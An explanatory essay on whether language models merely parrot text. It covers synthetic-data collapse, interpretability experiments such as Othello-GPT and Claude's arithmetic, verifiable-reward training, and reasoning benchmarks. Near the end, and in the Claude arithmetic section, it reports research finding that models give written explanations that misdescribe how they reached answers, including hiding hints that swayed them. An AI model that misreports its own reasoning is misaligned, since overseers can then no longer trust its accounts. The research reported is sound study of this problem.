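There was good reason to expect training on model output to fail. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained a second copy on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a passage about medieval buildings had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. This decline, which they called "model collapse", happens partly because samples miss rare things. If a word makes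 up one token in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 tokens will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and a model trained on that sample won't learn to use it. Real training sets are much bigger, but they also contain much rarer words and facts.

This is very like photocopying a photocopy. But an office that keeps the original can always go back to it. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text at each stage, the decline was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), keeping all the original data and adding each generation's output to it. They worked out the consequences for linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data. If E is the error in the first generation, the error after n generations is

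$$E_{\text{replace}} = nE \qquad\qquad E_{\text{keep}} = E\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

After ten generations, the error is ten times as large if new data replaces the old, but only 1.55 times as large if the old data is kept, and it then stays below 1.65 times however many generations follow. Small language models trained on children's stories also got worse when new text replaced the old, but not when it was added to the old.

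Keeping the original data may not be enough. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that, in their mathematical model, adding more training data can stop improving the results when as little as 1 per cent of it is synthetic text. But all three studies used model output with little or no processing, which developers don't do.

### How developers use model output

Several developers have published figures on how much of their training text was written by models. Microsoft reported in December 2024 that synthetic text made up 40 per cent of Phi-4's training mixture, and web pages rewritten by models another 15 per cent. Alibaba trained Qwen3 (May 2025) on 36 trillion tokens, and says that trillions of these were textbooks, questions with answers, and code generated by its earlier models.

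Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 (July 2025) includes a small experiment on rewording. A model trained on a set of factual texts ten times answered 23.8 per cent of short factual questions correctly. A model trained once on each of ten differently worded versions got 28.9 per cent. Moonshot checked the reworded versions against the originals to make sure the meaning had not changed. The reworded versions contained no new facts, so they helped the model learn what was in the originals.

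In its report on R1 (January 2025), DeepSeek describes training smaller models from other companies on model output. It collected about 600,000 worked solutions from an earlier version of R1, keeping only those that were readable and had correct answers, and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition after this training. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of the same size by large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47 per cent. Copying R1's reasoning thus helped the small model more than learning from its own attempts.

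Discarding wrong answers adds information that the model did not have. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, a checker that picks out the correct attempt adds 3 bits of information. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) shows how much this can matter. Training the largest version on programs it had written did not help, and sometimes made it worse. Meta then ran the programs, returned the error messages to the model for correction, and kept only solutions that passed the tests. Meta used about a million of the resulting coding dialogues in training.

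So Chiang's prediction holds fairly well only for output that nobody has checked. Programs and sums are easy to check automatically, but developers have to rely on human readers or another model to assess a biography or an essay.

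## What researchers find inside the models

Comparing a model's output with its training text can show that a sentence is new, but not how the model produced it. Bender and colleagues also made a claim about how models produce text, writing that it is not grounded in any model of the world. Researchers can test such claims because they can record every number a network computes while it processes a text, and change those numbers to see how the output changes.

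### Probes and interventions

At each token, every layer of a transformer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for the next layer to use. Suppose we want to know if a network keeps track of whether a door in a story is open. We collect its activations on thousands of stories, label each set "open" or "closed", and train a small program, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe is accurate on new stories, the activations contain information about the door.

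A successful probe doesn't prove much by itself. The activations also contain information about the words of the story, and a powerful probe might compute the state of the door from that. To check for this, researchers run the same kind of probe on an untrained network, which passes on some information about the words but has learned nothing. The network may also not use the information the probe finds, just as the sound of an engine indicates a car's speed without affecting it.

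An intervention is a better test of whether the network uses this information. We change the activations until the probe reads "closed" instead of "open", then let the network continue writing. If it now writes that somebody opened the door before leaving, it was using the information. A table of word pairs goes straight from one word to the next, so it has nothing in between to change.

### A network that never saw the board

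The best-known experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "F4", and described the work in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The model had one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill, and its training data contained no rules, colours or pictures of the board. A list of moves doesn't directly give a disc's current colour, because a disc may change colour several times after a player places it.

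Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. They measured how often the network's top-ranked move was illegal, and how often probes misclassified a square as black, white or empty. A linear probe can only multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, while a non-linear probe is a small neural network.

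| | Random games | Championship games | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal moves | 0.01% | 5.17% | 93.29% |
| Squares misread by the best non-linear probe | 1.7% | 9.4% | 25.4% |
| Squares misread by the best linear probe | 20.4% | 23.6% | 26.7% |

To rule out memorisation, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves in Othello, from the random training games. A network trained on the rest still made illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time when tested on games it could not have seen.

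They then changed the activations so that the non-linear probe reported a different state for one square. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 such errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could have produced the altered board, and the network averaged 0.06 errors. This result is especially hard to explain by statistics about which moves follow which, since no training game could have led to those boards.

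### Mine and yours

Linear probes for disc colour had failed, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. If it stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black disc is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, so no fixed weight can turn the number into a colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about 99.6 per cent of the time in the best layer, compared with 75 per cent for linear probes for colour.

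This also made the intervention much simpler. If x is the list of activations and p is the direction that the probe associates with "mine", then

$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

changes a disc from "yours" to "mine", where α sets the size of the push. With this one addition in each layer, the average number of errors was 0.10, against 2.72 with no change.

The network seems to combine its model of the board with shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read correctly, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and his co-authors suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, because most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. But interventions on the board model still worked in late positions, which suggests that the network doesn't rely on shortcuts alone.

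### Addition on a circle

Researchers found what Othello-GPT represents, but did not fully explain how it calculates those representations. They have explained the calculation for a simpler task, modular addition, which is the arithmetic of a clock, where nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how small transformers do such sums. One of these transformers had a single layer and added numbers on a clock with 113 hours.

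The network turns numbers into angles. On a circle with 113 equal steps, each step is about 3.19 degrees. To add 60 and 70, it combines a turn of 191.2 degrees with one of 223.0 degrees, which makes 414.2. Taking away a full circle leaves 54.2 degrees, or 17 steps, and 17 is the right answer because 130 − 113 = 17. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry, such as

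$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

It then gives each possible answer c a score that is highest when c matches the sum. Leaving out the weights that the network gives to different circles, the score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

Each value of k stands for a circle with a different step size. With k = 1, the correct answer, 17, scores 1 and the wrong answer 18 scores 0.998, which is too close for a network with slightly inexact numbers to tell apart reliably. With k = 40, a step is about 127 degrees, so 17 still scores 1 but 18 scores −0.61. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for 17 and 0.39 for 18. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the original networks used between three and eight circles.

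At first, the network memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. Much later, it began quite suddenly to get the others right, a delayed improvement called grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method had been developing gradually before the improvement, and that the network later discarded the memorised answers. The network went from something like a table to a general rule while the training task stayed the same. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the change to the rule's greater efficiency. Chiang similarly said that the best way to compress a file of sums is to work out arithmetic.

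These networks learned only modular addition, and other training settings can produce different mechanisms. Earlier studies of networks trained on modular multiplication had found no such tidy method, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that these networks turn multiplication into addition by using a kind of logarithm, as a slide rule does. According to the paper, the calculation had looked messy because researchers analysed it with mathematics suited to addition. As with the black and white discs in Othello, failing to find a structure was weak evidence that it was absent.

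### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A commercial language model is much harder to analyse. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a second network that imitates parts of it. This second network has 30 million units called features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. The researchers traced how features affect one another, then tested their findings by suppressing or strengthening the corresponding activity in Claude.

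When Claude adds 36 and 59, two calculations run in parallel. One estimates the answer at around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. Claude uses a memorised table for the last digits, as most people do, but the rest is unlike the method taught in schools.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of these steps in its calculation. They think a model learns to give explanations by imitating the ones in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process. The parrot comparison therefore fits Claude's explanation better than it fits its addition.

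Claude also uses the feature for "6 plus 9" when nobody has asked for a sum, such as when it predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* in a list of academic references. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Claude predicted 1998 instead.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a less flattering conclusion about several other language models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found that the models did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, rather than following a general method or simply recalling memorised sums. They classify one neuron as responding to results between 4 and 6, and it raises the scores of answers such as "5" and "05". The sum comes from many neurons combined, so if some raise the scores of answers in the nineties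 and others raise the scores of answers ending in 5, then 95 gets the most support.

This is close to what Anthropic's researchers found in Claude, and they also call its methods heuristics. The disagreement is mainly about how impressed we should be. A rule for addition works on numbers of any length, but a collection of rules of thumb works only where the rules together cover the possible answers. We should expect a model that adds this way to be accurate on common kinds of sum and to fail on longer ones. We also can't infer from a model's correct answers that it has a general rule, just as we couldn't infer from GPT-4's success with a cipher shift of 3 that it could handle a shift of 2.

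### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude looks beyond the next word, which critics often take next-word prediction to rule out. They had Claude finish a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its second line ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written a word of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

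These features also affected the words in between. The "rabbit" feature helped to produce the word "like", which leads into a comparison. When the researchers suppressed the feature, Claude wrote towards "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted a feature for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. One line about the moon became a line about a meadow's "verdant green".

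Training on next-word prediction can lead a model to plan several words ahead, even though it writes one token at a time, because it can use the activations at earlier tokens when predicting later ones. If choosing a rhyme at the line break makes the last word of the next line easier to predict, doing so lowers the average loss.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude, in English, French and Chinese, for the opposite of "small". Much of the processing used the same features in all three languages, while other features selected the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with ones for "hot" taken from an English sentence, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the request. It is difficult to describe this as stitching together sequences of words, because the features they replaced were shared by words with no letters in common.

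The researchers chose successful cases to publish, so the examples are not a fair sample of everything Claude does. They found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, and say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful cases explain only a small part of the model. The examples show that such mechanisms exist, but not how much of Claude's writing depends on them.

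### Concepts a model could put into words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a broader study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for activations that a model could express as a word, whether or not it was about to write that word. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the activations makes the model more likely to write the token now or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. They could then list the words that the activations at any point most inclined the model to write. The method works only for concepts that correspond to a single token.

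For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. To test whether the "spider" direction simply contained some of the direction for "8", they compared swapping the intermediate word with swapping the answer, and found that swapping the intermediate word had its effect in earlier layers. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, a swap produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

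This set of expressible concepts accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the models' activations, and most of what the models compute lies outside it. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while researchers replaced the concept "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

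The researchers also suppressed the ten most active of these concepts at each token. Under the strongest suppression, Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell almost to zero. It did much better on school mathematics problems when it could write out its working, perhaps because the intermediate results were then on the page. These findings partly support the critics, because they show that a model can write fluently without the activity it needs for multi-step reasoning.

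Gurnee and colleagues compare the expressible concepts to a theory about which brain activity becomes conscious, but take no position on whether models have experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space* repeats a small part of their work using an open model and concludes that the original study doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

### Accurate predictions from a bad map

Each of these experiments looked for a particular structure and found it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues instead tested whether models that predict well have a consistent picture of the world. They trained transformers on taxi routes through New York, written as lists of turns. The models nearly always predicted legal turns, but the street map implied by their routes included streets that don't exist.

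The researchers tested whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes to the same corner, as it should if it tracks the taxi's position. Comparing only the next turn is too easy a test, because many corners allow the same turns. A model trained on random routes passed every time when the researchers compared single turns, but only half the time when they compared longer continuations. A model can therefore score highly at predicting the next token and still make large errors about the taxi's position.

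The researchers applied the same approach to the two versions of Othello-GPT and found that the one trained on random games had recovered the structure of the game, but the one trained on championship games had not. When they replaced a move the network had chosen with another legal one, the first version carried on almost perfectly and the second failed at once. Yet a probe could read more than 90 per cent of the squares correctly in the second version too. The probe's error rate of 9.4 per cent means about six wrong squares on a board of 64, which is enough to ruin a game.

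Expert players avoid most of the positions that random play produces, so the network trained on championship games was given few unusual boards. It was also trained on fewer than a hundredth as many games, and the comparison can't show whether the lack of variety or the smaller number of games explains the result. If variety matters, ordinary text may have a similar weakness, because people mostly write about situations that make sense. A model trained on it could then represent common situations well and unusual ones poorly.

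In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets, which it did very accurately. They then gave it a little data on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's law of gravity should extend the few examples correctly, but this one did not. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) adds that the failure occurred even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

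However, predicting a planet's next position doesn't require the concept of force. Kepler described the orbits as ellipses almost eighty years before Newton explained them, and an accurate geometrical description is also a model of the world, though a narrower one. The experiment shows that the network hadn't learned Newton's model, but not whether it had learned another. The difference still matters in practice, since Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on this kind of test also did better when retrained for new tasks that depend on the same laws.

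In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) conclude more generally that transformers rely mainly on surface statistics and so fail to form "globally consistent" representations. The taxi routes support the claim about consistency. But "surface statistics" poorly describes the Othello network trained on random games, which responds correctly to boards that no game could reach.

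### From structure to meaning

The interventions are strong evidence against the idea that a language model is a very large table of which words follow which. They also show that the inference Bender and colleagues drew from training data does not hold as a general rule, since the Othello network was trained only on moves and still developed a model of the board. Researchers have to determine subject by subject how far a chatbot has a model of anything outside its text, and the answer may well differ between arithmetic and street maps.

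The experiments are less decisive about meaning as Bender and Koller define it, which requires a link to what people intend. A computer program generated the random Othello games, so there were no intentions behind the moves. Bender and Koller could therefore describe the network's representation of the board, and the "spider" direction, as the deeper kind of syntax they had already said was not meaning.

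Piantadosi and Hill hold that much of a word's meaning lies in its role among other concepts. On this view, replacing "spider" with "ant" and getting six legs is direct evidence that a model has part of the meaning of both words. By the same standard, a model whose internal map of New York has streets that don't fit together captures only poorly what "left" and "right" mean there.

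## Do reasoning models still fit the comparisons?

Critics made all three comparisons before developers began large-scale training of models on problems whose solutions a computer can check. That training produced the reasoning models, whose results since 2025 show how far descriptions of GPT-3 or the first ChatGPT still apply.

### Rewarding correct answers

This training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls this the standard way to teach long reasoning, but says it is limited to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and competitive programming.

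One training step works as follows. Suppose the problem is 13 × 7. One time in four, the model remembers to carry the 2 and answers 91. Otherwise it forgets and answers 71. The training software samples four solutions, of which one is right. It then gives each solution a score, called an advantage, that compares its reward r with the average reward of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

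The average reward is 0.25, and σ, the standard deviation of the four rewards, is 0.433. The right solution therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The software changes the parameters to make solutions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

In a real network this affects billions of parameters. For illustration, suppose the model has only one, θ, which sets the probability of carrying at 1/(1 + e^−θ). Raising θ slightly increases the log-probability of a right solution at a rate of 0.75 and changes that of a wrong one at a rate of −0.25. With a step size of 1, the average over the four solutions gives

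$$\Delta\theta = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[1.73 \times 0.75 + 3 \times (-0.58) \times (-0.25)\right] \approx 0.43$$

The probability of carrying rises from 25 to 34 per cent. After many such steps on many problems, the model will nearly always carry.

The model would have received the same reward if it had found 91 by adding seven thirteens. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 describes a version, R1-Zero, that went straight from next-token prediction to this kind of training, without worked solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

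But the model can learn only from solutions it already writes at least occasionally. If all four answers are 71, the average reward is 0, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of failing eight times in a row. The network that produces the lucky solutions learned from human text, so a critic can still ask how much the rewards add.

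### Results from 2025 and 2026

FrontierMath is a set of hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest tier, Tier 4, has research-level problems with definite answers. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and then solved the only problem that no AI had solved.

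These two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected errors affecting 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and the new Tier 4 has 43 problems. The errors may have lowered the early models' scores, but they can't explain a score of 5 per cent. OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to many of the problems. However, Astra's score is so close to 100 per cent that it must also have solved nearly all of the problems Epoch withheld.

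ARC-AGI-3 is further from anything on the web. It consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best model available at the test's release in March 2026 scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

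On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game and manages its record of earlier moves. The lower score, 62.7 per cent, came from the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. The higher score relied on features OpenAI had designed for managing long records. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, fairly describes the 37-point gap between the two scores, but not the rise to 62.7.

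On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, but somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI says that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and other mathematicians have had almost no time to look for them. The number of manuscripts also doesn't show how often the model failed.

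A valid proof may not be new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that GPT-5 had found published solutions he did not know about. That was a useful literature search, and each of the 722 manuscripts will also need to be checked against published work.

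Models have done less well at research whose quality no program can check. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, this is the pattern one would expect from training on results that a program can check, such as whether code runs, because no program can decide whether a finding is worth publishing.

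### Kiwis, disks and river crossings

Studies by Apple researchers provided the best-known evidence against reasoning in language models. In *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. The models tested became less accurate when only the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent. In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis.

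The researchers suspected that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data. That is a good explanation of the kiwi mistake, since nearly every number in a school problem is meant to be used. But the most advanced model in the study was an early version of o1, which lost less accuracy than most, so the results are weak evidence about models from 2026.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on puzzles that can be made harder by adding pieces. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other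 puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

The researchers tested R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared some of them with versions that did not reason at length. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around 8 disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they were well below their length limit. Putting a correct method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, made no difference.

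The paper appeared in June 2025, and critics of AI cited it as proof that reasoning models were "mere stochastic parrots", according to Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. The most widely read objection came within days from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, most of which Claude Opus wrote. It makes three main points:

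- Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, yet the researchers marked the models as having failed.
- Long answers may not fit. Lawsen allows 10 tokens per move, so a list of moves for 15 disks would take about 330,000 tokens, and Claude and R1 could write at most 64,000. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".
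- When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one. He ran only a few trials.

The first point is right. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those puzzles, but the reason they gave was that the "puzzle dynamics" change at six pairs. They didn't mention that the puzzles had no solution. They also pointed out that most models had already failed the puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve.

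The second point doesn't explain the collapse at 8 disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this in a revised version and suggests that models stop early by choice. But Shojaee and colleagues found that with 8 disks the first illegal move typically came after about 40 moves, and a choice to stop early doesn't alone explain an illegal move. As for the third point, the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model may well have memorised the program.

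Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without progress. In River Crossing, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but struggled with 5 pairs and a boat for three. The number of pieces is a poor measure of difficulty because a boat for four lets the model repeat one simple pattern.

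So models from the first half of 2025, at least, did have trouble carrying out long procedures. Later models are better at this. Akshit Sinha and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (September 2025), had models keep a running total according to simple instructions, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in one go.

The River Crossing results also fit the autocomplete comparison. Claude could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that this is because large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. McCoy and colleagues explained GPT-4's trouble with unusual ciphers in the same way, so the traces of next-word prediction they found in o1 may not be unique to that model.

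### New abilities or better odds?

The most important dispute about reasoning models is whether reinforcement learning teaches them anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it mostly makes a model more likely to write solutions that it could already write. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, then

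$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 10 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average score with one attempt at each problem rises from 6 to 45 per cent, but if it gets 256 attempts at each and needs to succeed only once, its average falls from almost 100 per cent to 50.

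Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures, using models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the score with one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the score with 256 attempts. By contrast, a model that had learned from R1's worked solutions stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested.

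Critics can use this result to argue that a reasoning model is the same text predictor as before, only more likely to give the right answer. But that means accepting that the earlier text predictor could already solve hard competition problems, which is more than the parrot comparison would lead most people to expect. A model that is right once in 256 attempts is also of little use unless there is some way to tell which attempt was right.

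Some of the base models' successes may have been guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23 per cent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the working for some of the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 of these in one set of school problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that a base model often reached the right answer by faulty steps. It also reports that the trained model stayed ahead, however many attempts were allowed, when only solutions with sound working were counted. But another language model judged the working, and it may have made mistakes.

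*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) questions the distinction itself. A model that gets each step of a solution right 60 per cent of the time will complete 20 steps about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises its accuracy to 90 per cent per step, it will succeed about once in eight attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that was out of reach. (The same arithmetic gave LeCun his argument that long answers must fail, but here it shows how much a model gains from being more careful.)

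Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested this more directly in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025). They first taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two of them in a row. The model learned to combine pairs it had not practised and to chain more than two operations, but a model trained on the same data by next-token prediction did not.

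Newer work suggests that training does enable models to solve some problems they couldn't solve before. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model increasingly lost the ability to solve others, so the gain did not show in the total number solved. Part of that gain could be luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row and may succeed in the next 256 without having learned anything. Luck is less likely to explain the paper's finding that training on only the hardest group of problems raised the total above the base model's.

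Cai and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with training on worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they showed the model solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, then resumed reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised the score with 256 attempts by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The result supports Yue and colleagues' view of ordinary reinforcement learning, and the improvement depended on worked solutions from a teacher.

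*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarises the dispute by concluding that models may learn to combine skills from their earlier training, but that it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. All of these experiments used fairly small open models. The best commercial models have had far more reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't run the same comparison on them without access to their base models.

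### Is the written reasoning the real reasoning?

Even if a reasoning model gets the right answer, its chain of thought may not show how. The reward in training usually depends only on the final answer, so the model isn't directly rewarded for describing its reasoning accurately.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent. In the other cases, the models argued for the answer without mentioning the hint.

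In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Kaya Stechly and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through mazes and to write out the steps of a standard search method before each answer. They trained other models on steps taken from unrelated mazes, and these did about as well, sometimes better. The extra text can therefore help a model for reasons unrelated to the text's apparent meaning.

These findings are evidence against treating a sensible-looking chain of thought as proof of reasoning. It may only imitate how people explain themselves, much like Claude's claim to have carried the 1. But the findings don't rule out something like reasoning, because some process in the model still has to produce the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that the doubts apply less to hard tasks. A model can use a simple hint without mentioning it, but when a task is too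 complicated to do without written working, that working has to include some of the actual steps.

### Claims and outcomes

In November 2024, two months after OpenAI released the preview of o1, Bender gave a lecture at Harvey Mudd College called *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (2024). On a slide about using chatbots in place of search engines, she wrote that when the output is correct, "this is just by chance". The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* reports that she added, "You might as well be asking a Magic 8 ball, right?"

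Bender's remark is false if "by chance" means that the answers are no better than guesses. A random guess at an AIME answer is right once in 1,000 times, and R1-Zero was right 71 per cent of the time. She may instead have meant that training rewards likely text, so any truth in the output is a side effect. That describes a base model reasonably well, but it is a poor description of a model that has gone through millions of steps like the one with 13 × 7, where the software strengthened whatever led to the right answer. Her remark is more accurate for the questions people put to search engines, many of which have no answer that a program can check.

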